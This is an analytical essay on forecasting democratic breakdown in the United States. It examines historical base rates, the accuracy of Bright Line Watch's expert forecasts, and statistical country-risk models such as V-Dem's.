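Suppose that no democracy in some group has failed in N country-years. The true risk could still be above zero, and the group may have been lucky. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of getting through N independent years without a failure is (1 − h)^N. To find the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − h)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When h is small, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, so

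h ≈ 3/N

The 736 years that Przeworski and Limongi counted give an upper bound of 0.41% a year, or about 4% over ten years. The 1,000 years up to 1999 give 0.3% a year, or 3% over ten years. A record of that length with no breakdowns is therefore compatible with a risk about ten times Treisman's estimate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 3,000 would take 9,000 years without a breakdown.

Treisman's figure is lower because the model is also fitted to data from poorer and younger democracies, many of which failed. In those data, risk falls as income and democratic experience rise, and the model extends that trend to American levels of income. The trend may well continue that far, but no democracy nearly that rich has failed, so past breakdowns can't show whether it does.

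The upper bound should probably be even higher, because the 1,000 country-years are not independent. They come from 35 countries in the same half-century, many of them allies.

### Which countries are like the United States?

The United States belongs to many reference classes. It is a rich democracy, an old one, and one whose president tried to stay in office after losing an election and later returned to power. Each class gives a different base rate of breakdown, which is known as the reference-class problem.

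In 2018, American democracy had lasted 218 years by Polity's count but 98 by V-Dem's, which starts after women won the vote. Some scholars would start the count in the 1970s, after the civil rights movement. Treisman replies that the result would hold whichever date is used, because 73% of the breakdowns in the Polity data happened in countries that had been democracies for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000.

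The rate is much higher among countries with populist leaders. Kurt Weyland, whose work Brownlee and Miao cite as reassuring, studied thirty populist leaders in Europe and the Americas and found that six had "suffocated democracy". That is one in five, about sixty times Treisman's 0.33% over ten years. The rate is probably too high for the United States, because some of those leaders governed poorer countries with weaker courts.

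A forecaster can combine the classes by weighting them. For example, rich and old democracies, with a ten-year risk of 0.33%, could get 90% of the weight, and populist governments 10%, with their 20% also treated as a ten-year risk. The combined estimate is about 2.3%, nearly all of it from the populist governments. Two people who accept every number in Treisman's model can still differ by a factor of five or ten if they differ in how much they trust the comparison with populist governments.

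In a February 2026 passage that appears in Political Wire's *Don’t Discount American Democracy’s Resilience* (2026), the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that no country with as long a democratic tradition as the United States has faced a threat this serious. Silver was arguing against despair, but the lack of precedent also weakens the optimists' case, since a base rate requires comparable earlier cases.

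### Erosion and collapse

Much of the worry about the United States concerns gradual erosion by an elected government. Historical base rates include breakdowns caused by elected leaders as well as coups. In the Polity data, elected leaders who undermined the system from within account for nearly half of breakdowns, coups for 44% and foreign invasions for about 8%. When Treisman modelled coups and takeovers by incumbents separately, doubling a country's income cut the risk of a coup by about 42% and the risk of a takeover by about a third.

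The model also accounts for past erosion, because a country's latest democracy score is one of the factors. In the V-Dem version, a drop of 0.1 on the electoral democracy index, which is the drop V-Dem requires for an episode of erosion, multiplies the hazard by about 3.6. That would raise the American estimate from 0.07% to about 0.25% a year, or 2.5% over ten years.

Przeworski and Limongi's explanation of why wealth protects democracy seems to fit coups better than takeovers by elected leaders. It assumes that taking power means a destructive fight. A president who replaces prosecutors and pressures broadcasters destroys little property, so the losses that are supposed to deter people in rich countries may be much smaller.

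Brownlee and Miao found that 30 democracies backslid between 2000 and 2019, and that eight of these, about a quarter, broke down. Another 20 democracies, roughly a fifth of the rest, broke down without backsliding first. They therefore call the connection between backsliding and breakdown weak. By contrast, a 2020 V-Dem working paper they cite found that more than two-thirds of backsliding democracies eventually broke down. That study went back to 1900, so its cases had much longer to break down.

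The journal that published Brownlee and Miao's article also printed a reply, Mounk's *The Danger is Real* (2022). Mounk objected that they had counted Hungary, Poland, Brazil and the United States as democracies that backslid and survived, although the outcome in each country was still undecided. Counting every unfinished case as a survival makes the survival rate look high. Mounk also thought that a yes-or-no definition of breakdown left out most of what mattered, such as the jailing of government critics in Turkey and the expulsion of a leading university from Hungary.

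Statisticians call a case censored when its records stop before the outcome is known. Censoring does little to distort estimates of the yearly risk of breakdown, which need only the number of years each unfinished case has survived so far, and Mounk accepts that wealth is still a powerful predictor of stability. Censoring is a bigger problem for the claim that 22 of the 30 backsliders survived. The four cases have since diverged. Brazilian voters removed Jair Bolsonaro the month the articles appeared, and Polish voters removed Law and Justice a year later. V-Dem already classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy in 2022, but Brownlee and Miao noted that no other major research team did. The United States suffered a much steeper democratic decline in 2025 than any it had experienced by 2022.

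Democracies that survive can still suffer lasting damage. Kaufman finds that few, if any, countries that recovered from backsliding returned to their earlier level of democracy, and expects the same for the United States even if its elections continue to work.

### Have the conditions changed?

Base rates from the past apply only if the causes of breakdown remain roughly the same. Treisman tested this by fitting a model to data up to 1999, using only income and the strength of the state, and using it to predict the number of breakdowns from 2000 to 2018. The prediction was very close on three of the four measures. On Polity's measure, for example, the model correctly predicted 22 breakdowns. On V-Dem's measure it predicted 19, but there were 40. Adding economic growth and each country's democratic history raised that prediction to 46. The past seems to be a reasonable guide to the total number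 of breakdowns worldwide, if the model includes enough about each country.

The way democracies fail has changed more than the rate at which they fail. Brownlee and Miao found that after 2000 the yearly risk of a coup fell by 0.9 percentage points while the risk of a takeover by the executive rose by 0.6. They calculate that the average democracy has been slightly safer since 2000 than before.

Inequality may be a newer danger. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, find that more unequal democracies, including rich and long-established ones, are more likely to elect leaders who erode them. Treisman found no link between inequality and breakdown over a longer period, but Rau and Stokes studied erosion in this century, so both results could be correct. Kaufman makes the related point that globalisation and rising inequality have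 worn down the bargain that kept rich democracies stable after 1945, in which workers accepted capitalism in return for social protection. The American version of that bargain was always thinner than others. Kaufman still thinks national wealth greatly improves the odds that the United States will keep minimally democratic elections.

The researchers who produced the most reassuring numbers have become more cautious about them. In 2018 Treisman described a breakdown of American democracy as possible but highly unlikely. In a 2026 interview for Gultasli's *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, he said nobody yet knew whether the country was going through a severe challenge that democracy would survive or a long-term decline. He thinks people living through a downturn cannot tell whether it is part of a cycle or a new trend, although everyone who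 announced the end of democracy in an earlier downturn has so far been wrong.

In a diary from the spring of 2025, Przeworski (2025) used a statistical model to estimate the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States. Given the country's high income and 23 changes of party in the presidency, the estimate was 1 in 1.8 million country-years. Przeworski rounded this to zero, then wrote that neither theory nor statistics had helped in understanding what was happening.

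In *Midterms*, a post first written in February and republished in July, Przeworski (2026) considered eight ways in which unpopular leaders elsewhere have held on to power, including changing the electoral rules, jailing opponents and outright fraud. Przeworski thought most of them could not work in the United States for a party with about 40% support, but was less sure about the intimidation of voters. Przeworski predicted that the Republicans would lose at least the House, and perhaps both chambers, in the November elections. The post ends by calling history "a poor guide to predict what will happen", and the forecast did not use the 1 in 1.8 million figure.

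## How accurate surveyed political scientists have been

Przeworski's midterm forecast relied on judgment and came true, but one good forecast is weak evidence about expert judgment in general. The best record for the United States comes from Bright Line Watch, which has asked hundreds of political scientists to estimate probabilities and can now check many of those estimates. Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025) reports that Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, led that check.

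Little started with 82 events from four surveys and coded 73 of them as clearly bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to political violence that kills more than 10 people. The other nine were neutral, such as Joe Biden winning the Democratic nomination in 2024, and were too few to show whether the experts also misjudged events with no bearing on democracy. Of the 73 negative events, 69 had a clear outcome by November 2024.

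On average, the experts gave these events a 45% chance, and 22% of them happened. The gap was widest in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and only 11% of the events happened, partly because many of them depended on Trump losing.

If the 69 outcomes were independent, the standard error of the 22% figure would be √(0.22 × 0.78 / 69), or about 5 percentage points, and luck could hardly explain a gap of 23 points. But the outcomes are correlated. If they carry only as much information as nine independent outcomes, the standard error is about 14 points and luck becomes a possible explanation. Even so, Little is fairly confident that luck did not cause the gap, because it was large and appeared consistently across the four surveys.

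### What a 90% forecast was worth

The experts' errors grew as their forecasts rose. Individual experts' forecasts below 10% were about right, averaging 5% for events that happened 3% of the time. Events that an expert gave a 40–50% chance happened less than 25% of the time, and those given more than a 90% chance happened only 61% of the time.

The panel's median forecast for each event did a much better job of separating the events that happened from those that did not:

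| Median forecast | Events | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 40 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 13 | 1 |
| Above 75% | 16 | 13 |

Little reports the top and bottom rows, and the middle row follows by subtraction if 22% of 69 means 15 events. The one event that happened despite a median below 50% was the indictment of Hunter Biden by the end of 2023. The three that did not happen despite a median above 75% were a pre-emptive pardon for Rudy Giuliani or employees of the Trump Organization, and two things Trump might have done while votes were being cast or counted in 2024. One was to attack the late shift towards Democrats as officials counted postal votes, and the other was to encourage violence or intimidation. Trump had much less reason to do either after winning. (Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) counts two such misses, not three.)

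A high median forecast is more reliable than a high forecast from one expert, who may be unusually alarmed. The median exceeds 75% only if at least half the panel's forecasts do.

The middle row is the most surprising. Events that the panel thought somewhat more likely than not happened about one time in 13, not much more often than events it thought unlikely. Some of these forecasts may not have expressed a belief. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) points out that an answer of around 50% to a yes-or-no question often means the respondent doesn't know.

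### Which experts did better

Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and made the best forecasts. Their Brier score was below 0.2, but they overestimated the chance of negative events by almost 20 percentage points. Scholars of international relations, comparative politics and political theory were somewhat more pessimistic and less accurate. Respondents in other subfields or outside political science made the worst forecasts, scoring only slightly better than the benchmark of 0.25.

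Forecast accuracy also varied with experts' opinions of American democracy. Little split the panel into four groups by their ratings of it on the 0–100 scale. The quarter who gave the lowest ratings overestimated the most and did little better than chance. The other three quarters were less pessimistic and more accurate. Across all the surveys, experts rated American democracy 65 on average, while those whose forecasts were within 10 points of being unbiased rated it 70.

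Experts who rate American democracy low also tend to overestimate the chance of abuses, which is relevant to Little and Meng's argument about pessimistic coders. Their low ratings may still be accurate, since someone can be right that institutions are weak and still overestimate the chance of a particular abuse within a particular period.

Experts who had answered only one or two surveys were the most pessimistic and least accurate, while those who had answered ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate. Practice might explain this, or more careful forecasters might be the ones who keep answering. Different surveys also asked about different events, some much harder to forecast than others, which may have affected the comparison.

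These differences are smaller than the error the groups shared. Choosing the right experts would have helped, but even the most accurate group forecast far more trouble than there was.

### Correcting for pessimism

If experts are too pessimistic in a consistent way, it should be possible to correct their forecasts. Little did this by fitting a smooth curve that links the forecast for an event to how often such events had happened. The method lets the curve bend where the data require it but keeps every result between 0% and 100%. Anyone with a new forecast can then read the adjusted probability off the curve. Little fitted one curve to the individual forecasts and another to the medians, which gives four scores to compare with two simple rules:

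| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| Individual experts, raw | 0.20 |
| Median of all experts, raw | 0.17 |
| Always saying 22% | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, adjusted | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts, adjusted | 0.10 |

The score of 0.20 may slightly overstate individual experts' accuracy, because Little also puts their improvement over chance at 13%, which implies a score closer to 0.22.

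Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out. This is mathematically guaranteed for a group's mean forecast, whose squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Little's analysis used the median, which usually behaves similarly.

Most of the improvement from the correction comes from removing the overall bias. A Brier score is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around that average. The average error was 45% minus 22%, or 0.23, and its square is about 0.05. Subtracting 23 points from every expert's forecast would therefore have cut the individual score from 0.20 to about 0.15, almost as low as the 0.14 from Little's curve. It would have cut the median's score to about 0.12, if the medians were too high by the same amount.

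The raw scores look poor next to the rule of giving every event a 22% probability, which matched the panel's median and beat the typical expert without using any knowledge of politics. Choosing 22% takes a little hindsight, but any fixed probability between 5% and 39% would have scored better than 0.20. Someone who assumed that most alarming events don't happen would probably have chosen a number in that range.

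Among the expert forecasts, only the adjusted median clearly beats this rule, with about 40% less error. This is good evidence that the panel had useful knowledge. Its medians had very good discrimination, and the experts' main mistake was in judging the overall level of danger.

However, the 0.10 probably overstates the curve's accuracy, because Little fitted the curve to the same 69 outcomes used to score it and does not mention holding any events back. A curve fitted to past results will nearly always match those results better than new ones. With hindsight, even a simple rule can beat Little's curve. Predicting with certainty that every event with a median above 75% would happen, and that no others would, gives only five errors in 69 and a Brier score of about 0.07. But nobody would have had a good reason to choose 75% as the cut-off before seeing the outcomes.

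A fairer test would be to fit the curve to three of the surveys and score it on the fourth. If the fourth were October 2024, the curve's forecasts would probably still have been too pessimistic, because only 11% of that survey's events happened and the rate in the other three must therefore have been above 22%.

### Nine forecasts about Trump's second term

Little's study appeared alongside a Bright Line Watch survey from November 2024, just after Trump's victory, in which 539 political scientists estimated the chances of events in the coming term. Little applied the correction to their forecasts of nine negative events. Because the outcomes were still unknown, these forecasts provide a fresh test of both the experts and the correction.

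Bright Line Watch gives adjusted forecasts for two of the events, 41% for a board to review generals and 14% for the removal of the Senate parliamentarian, the official who advises on the chamber's rules. The adjusted forecast for suspending a prosecution is essentially the same as the raw one. The figures marked "about" in the table below are estimates from a straight line drawn through the 41% and 14% points on a log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The line gives about 57% for a self-pardon and about 50% for an investigation of a leading Democrat, which is close to Bright Line Watch's description of both as more likely than not.

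| Event | Raw median | Adjusted median | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration has a prosecution over the 2020 election or January 6 suspended | 98% | 98% | Happened |
| Trump pardons himself | 79% | About 57% | Open |
| Administration has Biden or another leading Democrat investigated | 75% | About 50% | Happened |
| Trump creates a board to review generals and recommend removals | 70% | 41% | Open |
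| Administration detains and deports millions | 67% | About 36% | Open |
| Appointees use the Federal Communications Commission to challenge a broadcast licence | 65% | About 33% | Arguable |
| Administration fires tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | About 30% | Happened |
| Senate parliamentarian removed by 30 June 2025 | 50% | 14% | Did not happen |
| Trump attempts to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | About 10% | Open |

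Some of these outcomes are clear. Trump pardoned nearly everyone charged over the attack on the Capitol, as Bright Line Watch recorded within weeks of the inauguration. Federal agencies fired tens of thousands of employees in 2025, although courts ordered some of them reinstated. Elizabeth MacDonough, the parliamentarian, was still in office when the June deadline passed.

Whether a leading Democrat was investigated is more open to interpretation. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) lists among the events of late 2025 a social media message in which Trump directed Attorney General Pam Bondi to prosecute his political enemies. The Justice Department charged James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, the Democratic attorney general of New York, and a federal judge dismissed both cases. The survey's wording is loose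 enough for this to count as a Yes. A stricter Metaculus question counts only presidents, vice presidents, top congressional leaders and impeachment managers. It was still open in August 2026, when forecasters put the chance of a Yes at 45%.

The forecast about broadcast licences is the hardest to judge. Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, revived complaints against stations belonging to the main networks in January 2025 and later threatened ABC stations over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The survey had no resolution criteria for deciding whether such complaints and threats "challenge" a licence.

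On the four clear or fairly clear outcomes, the raw medians score

(0.02² + 0.25² + 0.37² + 0.50²) / 4 = 0.11

and the adjusted medians score

(0.02² + 0.50² + 0.70² + 0.14²) / 4 = 0.19

The experts' pessimistic forecasts were therefore better than the adjusted ones. If the broadcast licences count as a Yes, the raw medians still score 0.11 and the adjusted ones score 0.24, about as bad as always saying 50%. If they count as a No, both score 0.17. Treating 75% as the cut-off would have been wrong about only five of the 69 earlier events, but it has already been wrong about two of these four.

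But the test is biased in favour of the pessimists for now. An event can happen on any day, which settles the question, but most of these events cannot be ruled out until Trump's term ends in January 2029. Scoring only the settled questions therefore counts nearly all the successes of a pessimistic forecast and leaves out many of its failures. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this bias in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events. Only 35 of those events had been settled before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised how often events happened at a given forecast probability by 1.47 percentage points. Such cases make up a far larger share of the nine Trump forecasts.

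The bias disappears once every question has closed. If none of the four open events happens by January 2029 and the licences count as a Yes, four of the nine events (44%) will have happened. The raw forecasts average 68% and the adjusted forecasts about 41%, so Little's correction would have brought the average close to the actual rate. The raw medians would score 0.26, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, and the adjusted medians would score 0.20, which is twice as bad as the 0.10 they scored on past events.

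That result could easily change. If the administration did deport millions of people, the raw medians would be ahead again, by 0.22 to 0.24. That event could be hard to score, though, because the administration's departure totals include people it says left voluntarily.

A forecast of 22% for every event would score 0.30 in the same scenario, worse than either set of medians. The 22% came from surveys in which many events concerned elections or the Biden years. A president can order most of the nine events, so past surveys were probably a poor basis for predicting them. The correction has the same weakness, since it assumes that experts will remain too pessimistic by the same amount whoever is in power.

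### Forecasts made after the inauguration

The February 2025 survey is another small test, this time with precise resolution criteria. The median forecast among its 520 experts was a 51% chance that Trump would formally invoke the Insurrection Act before 2026, which would allow the use of troops at home. The median was 40% for Trump using a constitutional power to adjourn Congress in the same period, and 67% for the Justice Department announcing an investigation or prosecution of a Democrat who had held one of a short list of high offices.

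None of the three events happened in time. Good Judgment Open's *Will the US president invoke the Insurrection Act before 20 January 2026?* resolved as No, Trump did not adjourn Congress, and Metaculus's similar but longer-running question about high-profile Democrats had not resolved as Yes by August 2026. The raw medians score 0.29. The adjusted medians from the same line as before are about 15%, 7% and 36%, and they score 0.05.

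This comparison is biased in the opposite direction, because Bright Line Watch highlighted these questions as ones where the experts' forecasts were well above those of the Metaculus forecasters. But it shows how much a question's wording matters. The administration's pursuit of its opponents in 2025 counts as a success for the experts' November forecast of 75% and a failure for their February forecast of 67%.

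The experts have also forecast their own future ratings of American democracy. In November 2024, when the average rating was 67, they expected it to fall to 53 by 2027. It reached 53 by April 2025, so they were roughly right about the size of the fall, though it came sooner than they expected. In February 2025, when the rating was 55, they expected 47 by 2027, but by July 2026 it had risen to 60. Their first forecast seems to have been better than their second, which they made during the decline and which assumed it would continue, when it mostly stopped.

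In July 2026, Bright Line Watch was still adjusting the experts' median forecasts for pessimism, using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes. It also asked the experts how likely attempts to erode democracy were to succeed if made. For example, they gave a 27% chance that a losing candidate for governor or senator who refused to concede would prevent the winner from taking office on time. The researchers think this estimate is probably too high, but they have no earlier forecasts of the same kind to base a correction on.

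### Social scientists against simple rules

Other researchers, like political scientists, have struggled to beat a simple rule. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, by Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, reports the results of two tournaments on social trends in the United States. The Forecasting Collaborative, a project open to behavioural, social and data scientists, ran both. The trends were 12 monthly series, including support for each party, political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. In the first tournament, 86 teams received just over three years of past data and forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. Six months into the first tournament, the organisers ran a second with newer data and 120 teams.

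The researchers compared the teams' forecasts with three rules that need no theory: predict the historical average, assume the series will drift at random from its current value, or extend a straight line through past data. The teams beat all three rules on only one of the 12 series in the first tournament and on five in the second. For political polarisation in the second tournament, the straight line's error was about half the teams' error.

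In the first tournament, the teams of social scientists did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from a sample of 802 Americans who received the same data. The teams did better on four of the series, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

Teams that had published research on a topic forecast it more accurately, just as the specialists in American politics on Bright Line Watch's panel made better forecasts about American democracy. Simple models did better than complicated ones. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's. Teams that used the historical data were more accurate, and ignoring the data did not work better for any series.

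That last finding may help explain the pessimism of Bright Line Watch's experts. They were judging single events, often without a list of similar past events to show how rarely such things happen. Little's correction adds that information after the experts have answered. Giving them the base rate beforehand, as the tournament's organisers did with past trends, might work better, though the experts could still decide that the past was no guide to Trump.

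Little also points to a study of threats to humanity's survival in which experts were much more pessimistic than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the two groups have since been about equally accurate on short-run questions. We can't tell from those results which group is right about the distant catastrophes.

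The tournaments were a hard test because they began in the first months of the pandemic. Many of the trends moved in unusual ways between May and October 2020, and the teams' errors were larger in those months than in the next six. Grossmann and colleagues found that teams that entered both tournaments forecast the same later months more accurately once they had seen data from the start of the pandemic. But the simple rules were also tested during the pandemic, using the same data.

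## How well statistical models predict which countries will decline

A country-risk model starts from a list of countries that declined in the past. Researchers look for what those countries had in common beforehand and use the result to estimate every country's current probability of decline. Bright Line Watch's experts often had no list of similar past events to work from.

The Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency, has sponsored some of the best-known work of this kind. V-Dem and several independent researchers have since built models. Few of them published forecasts early and precisely enough for anyone to check now.

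### Training and testing a model

Researchers train these models on a large table with one row for each country in each year. Each row records facts about the country that year, such as its income, its past coups and V-Dem's ratings of its courts and press, along with whether it declined soon afterwards. An algorithm searches the rows for combinations of facts that tended to come before a decline. The trained model then uses a country's latest row to estimate the probability that it will decline soon.

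For its model, V-Dem defines a decline, or "adverse regime transition", as a drop of at least one step on its four-category scale within the next two years. A change from liberal to electoral democracy counts the same as a democratic breakdown.

The training data starts in 1970 and has more than 7,000 rows. V-Dem averages the predictions of three algorithms. The first is a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weight of unhelpful variables towards zero. The second is a random forest, which averages many decision trees that each use a random part of the data. The third is gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

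Warode, Winkler and Wirth (2022), in *Data for Democracy*, a student project that used V-Dem's data, counted 335 downward moves and nearly 7,700 country-years without one. With over 400 variables and only 335 declines, a model could match every past decline to some quirk of the country and still be useless for predicting the next one.

The usual safeguard is to test a model on years not used to train it. Warode and colleagues trained two algorithms on data from 1970–2015 and held back 2016–2020. The two scored about the same on the earlier data, but one did clearly better on the held-back years, and the researchers could not have predicted which one from the earlier scores.

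The test data need to come from later years than the training data, because a random split makes the test too easy. Hungary's data for 2014 are nearly the same as its data for 2015, so a model trained on one year has practically seen the answer when it is tested on the other. V-Dem's researchers therefore train on 1970–2009, use the 2010 data to forecast 2011–12, add another year to the training data, forecast 2012–13, and so on.

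Replaying a past forecast is still a little easier than real forecasting, because V-Dem keeps revising its past scores. A replayed forecast for 2011–12 may use 2010 ratings that experts gave after seeing what happened next. Only forecasts published in advance avoid this problem completely.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will decline and 80% of those that won't. At V-Dem's base rate of roughly 4% over two years, about 7 of its 169 countries will decline and 162 will not. The model flags about 5 of the 7 and wrongly flags about 32 of the 162, so only about one in seven flagged countries goes on to decline.

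| Model | Declines flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged countries that decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time on both kinds | 5 | 32 | 14% |
| Right 90% of the time on both kinds | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| Right 95% of the time on both kinds | 6 | 8 | 44% |
| Right on 80% of declines and 97% of other countries | 5 | 5 | 53% |

The last row shows that a model becomes much more reliable when it gets better at recognising safe countries, because there are so many of them. The first model could still help an aid agency decide where to send election monitors, because the countries it flags decline about 14 times as often as those it doesn't. But it would be a poor basis for announcing that any one of the 37 flagged countries is about to decline.

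The task force's global model, published by Jack Goldstone and several co-authors in 2010, reached just over 80% accuracy two years ahead. As Beger, Dorff and Ward explain in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), Goldstone's team compared each case of instability with a random selection of stable ones. This is a sensible way to find risk factors when events are rare, but it makes instability far more common in the sample than in the world. A model with the same accuracy will therefore raise many more false alarms for each correct one when applied to every country.

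Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. With a base rate of 4%, somebody who says every country is safe will be right 96% of the time.

### Irregular leadership changes in 2014

The task force also sponsored forecasts by Beger, Dorff and Ward, who tried to predict the removal of leaders in ways that break a country's own rules, such as coups, revolts and resignations under pressure from protesters. Their data contained 45 of these events in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014.

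They built seven small models, each on a theme such as protest, financial trouble or conflict in neighbouring countries. One part of each model estimates whether a country is at risk at all, mostly from things that change slowly, like wealth. The other part estimates when an event might come, from things that change month by month, like the number of protests. They combined the seven models, giving more weight to those that had done well on a separate stretch of data and whose predictions differed from the others'. The model of contagion between neighbours got 68% of the weight.

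The final test covered 8 country-months with an irregular change and 3,764 without. The combined model classified 99.2% of them correctly, but always predicting "no change" would have scored 99.8%. A better measure is how often the model ranks a random month with a change as riskier than a random month without one. It did so 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alarm threshold Beger and colleagues set, the model caught about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its alarms came within six months of a change.

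They delivered their forecasts for April to September 2014 on 8 May, using data up to March. Ukraine had the highest probability (28%), followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina (19%), Yemen (10%), Egypt (7%) and Thailand (6%). The clearest case in those six months was Thailand, where a court removed the prime minister in May and the army took power two weeks later. Ukraine's president had already fled in February, and his elected successor took office normally.

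Thailand's 6% was a reasonable forecast. The twenty highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, so the model predicted roughly one event among those countries, and roughly one happened. Burkina Faso was not among the twenty, but mass protests did not bring down its president until the end of October, a month after the forecast period ended.

These forecasts are only partly about democracy. The 45 events include the overthrow of dictators such as Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. They leave out cases where elected leaders weakened democracy and stayed in office, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary. Even a perfect model of irregular changes would therefore have missed most of the democratic erosion of the past 15 years.

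### V-Dem's ten countries for 2019–20

V-Dem's model was meant to catch that kind of erosion too. *Democracy Facing Global Challenges* (2019) named the ten countries most at risk of a drop in 2019–20. The table compares that list with the categories V-Dem later assigned in its 2020 and 2021 reports.

| Rank | Country | End of 2019 | End of 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Philippines | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Probably fell |
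| 2 | Fiji | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Fell |
| 3 | Mali | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Fell |
| 4 | Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Fell |
| 5 | Guatemala | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | Did not fall |
| 6 | Kosovo | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | Did not fall |
| 7 | Kyrgyzstan | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Fell |
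| 8 | Moldova | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | Did not fall |
| 9 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | Did not fall |
| 10 | Tanzania | Electoral autocracy | Electoral autocracy | Probably fell |

Six of the ten countries seem to have declined, including the four ranked highest. If ten countries had been chosen at random, fewer than one would have declined on average, given the 4% base rate. This result is much better than that of the 80% model, which had six false alarms for every hit.

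The score of six is generous, though, because it assumes that all six countries were electoral democracies. The 2019 report describes Fiji, Mali, Hungary and Kyrgyzstan that way. The Philippines and Tanzania were probably electoral democracies too, since an electoral autocracy could fall only by giving up multiparty elections, which is rare. If those two weren't, the score is four.

Some of the falls may also come from revised data. The 2019 report counted 99 democracies at the end of 2018. The 2020 edition counted 87 at the end of 2019, but it recorded only seven democracies, including Hungary, becoming electoral autocracies during that year. At least five of the twelve must therefore have dropped out because V-Dem changed its scores for earlier years. The 2020 edition alone might show that one or two of the six had fallen before the forecast period began.

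V-Dem's categories also miss some dramatic events. When soldiers overthrew Mali's president in August 2020, the country stayed in the same category because V-Dem had already classified it as an electoral autocracy.

### Too low rather than too high

V-Dem gave a 75% chance that at least two of the ten countries would fall. If the ten risks were equal and independent, each would be about 25%, and the expected number of falls would be 2.5. The chance of six or more falls would then be about 2%, but the chance of four or more would be about 22%, so how badly the model underestimated the danger depends on how the doubtful cases are counted.

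The replayed forecast for 2017–18 erred in the same direction. Its ten highest-risk countries were Kenya, Guinea-Bissau, Moldova, Albania, the Philippines, Togo, Mali, Lesotho, Ivory Coast and Kosovo. The most likely number of falls was three, but five happened. V-Dem's simulations gave a 14% chance of five or more. Most of the falls reflected serious problems. Togo's government, for instance, had banned protests and imprisoned opposition leaders.

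Unlike Bright Line Watch's experts, V-Dem's model underestimated the probability of bad events, at least in the riskiest countries. The most likely reason is that declines had become more common. Fourteen countries (8.3%) declined in 2017–18, about double the long-run rate, and a model trained mostly on data from the 1970s to the 2000s will be slow to adjust. Treisman's simplest model also predicted too few breakdowns after 2000, as measured by V-Dem.

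A higher base rate also makes each alarm more likely to be right. At a base rate of 8.3%, the imaginary 80% model would have 11 hits and 31 false alarms, so more than a quarter of its alarms would be right instead of a seventh.

### The declines that were not on the list

The top-ten list had six hits but caught at most 40% of the declines in its two years. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020, nine countries dropped a category in V-Dem's tables, and none was on the list. India and Ivory Coast went from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy. India's decline alone affected about 1.4 billion people, far more than the six hits combined. Bhutan, Botswana, Chile, Portugal, Slovenia, Trinidad and Tobago, and Tunisia went from liberal to electoral democracy. Benin and Bolivia, which were electoral autocracies by the end of 2019, probably count as misses too.

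The list is only the top of a ranking of 169 countries, and the model may well have given some countries below it a fairly high risk. The model does well over the whole ranking. In the replayed forecasts for the 2010s, it had an 85% chance of ranking a country that declined above one that didn't. V-Dem also reports a stricter score, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged as the threshold for raising an alarm is lowered until every decline is caught. The model scored 0.45, while a forecaster who gave every country the base rate would score 0.04.

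But giving every country the same probability is a very weak baseline. A reader of V-Dem's 2020 report could have done much better without machine learning by predicting a drop in every country with a minus sign beside its category. At the end of 2019, 25 countries had a minus sign, and eight of them had dropped a category a year later. This rule would have missed only one decline, in Ivory Coast.

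This rule predicted declines one year ahead, while V-Dem's model predicted them two years ahead, and one year's results could be luck. Still, about a third of the rule's alarms were right, and it caught eight of nine declines. Its success suggests that much of predicting decline consists of identifying countries near a cutoff, where a small change in the ratings is enough to move them across it.

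Albania is the clearest example. In 2017 its score on one component fell from 0.80 to 0.79, just below the cut-off, and V-Dem reclassified it from a liberal to an electoral democracy. V-Dem used the case to illustrate the problem and expected Albania to move back and forth between those two categories. But the 2020 edition listed it as an electoral autocracy, and the 2021 edition as an electoral democracy again.

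Hungary was also near a boundary in 2018, and the 2019 report noted this in its main text, several pages before the forecasts. The difference is that Hungary's score on the liberal democracy index had dropped from 0.74 to 0.44 in ten years. A fair test of a model like V-Dem's would separate countries that crossed a boundary after a long slide from those that crossed it through small fluctuations, and check whether the model predicts the first group better than the minus signs do.

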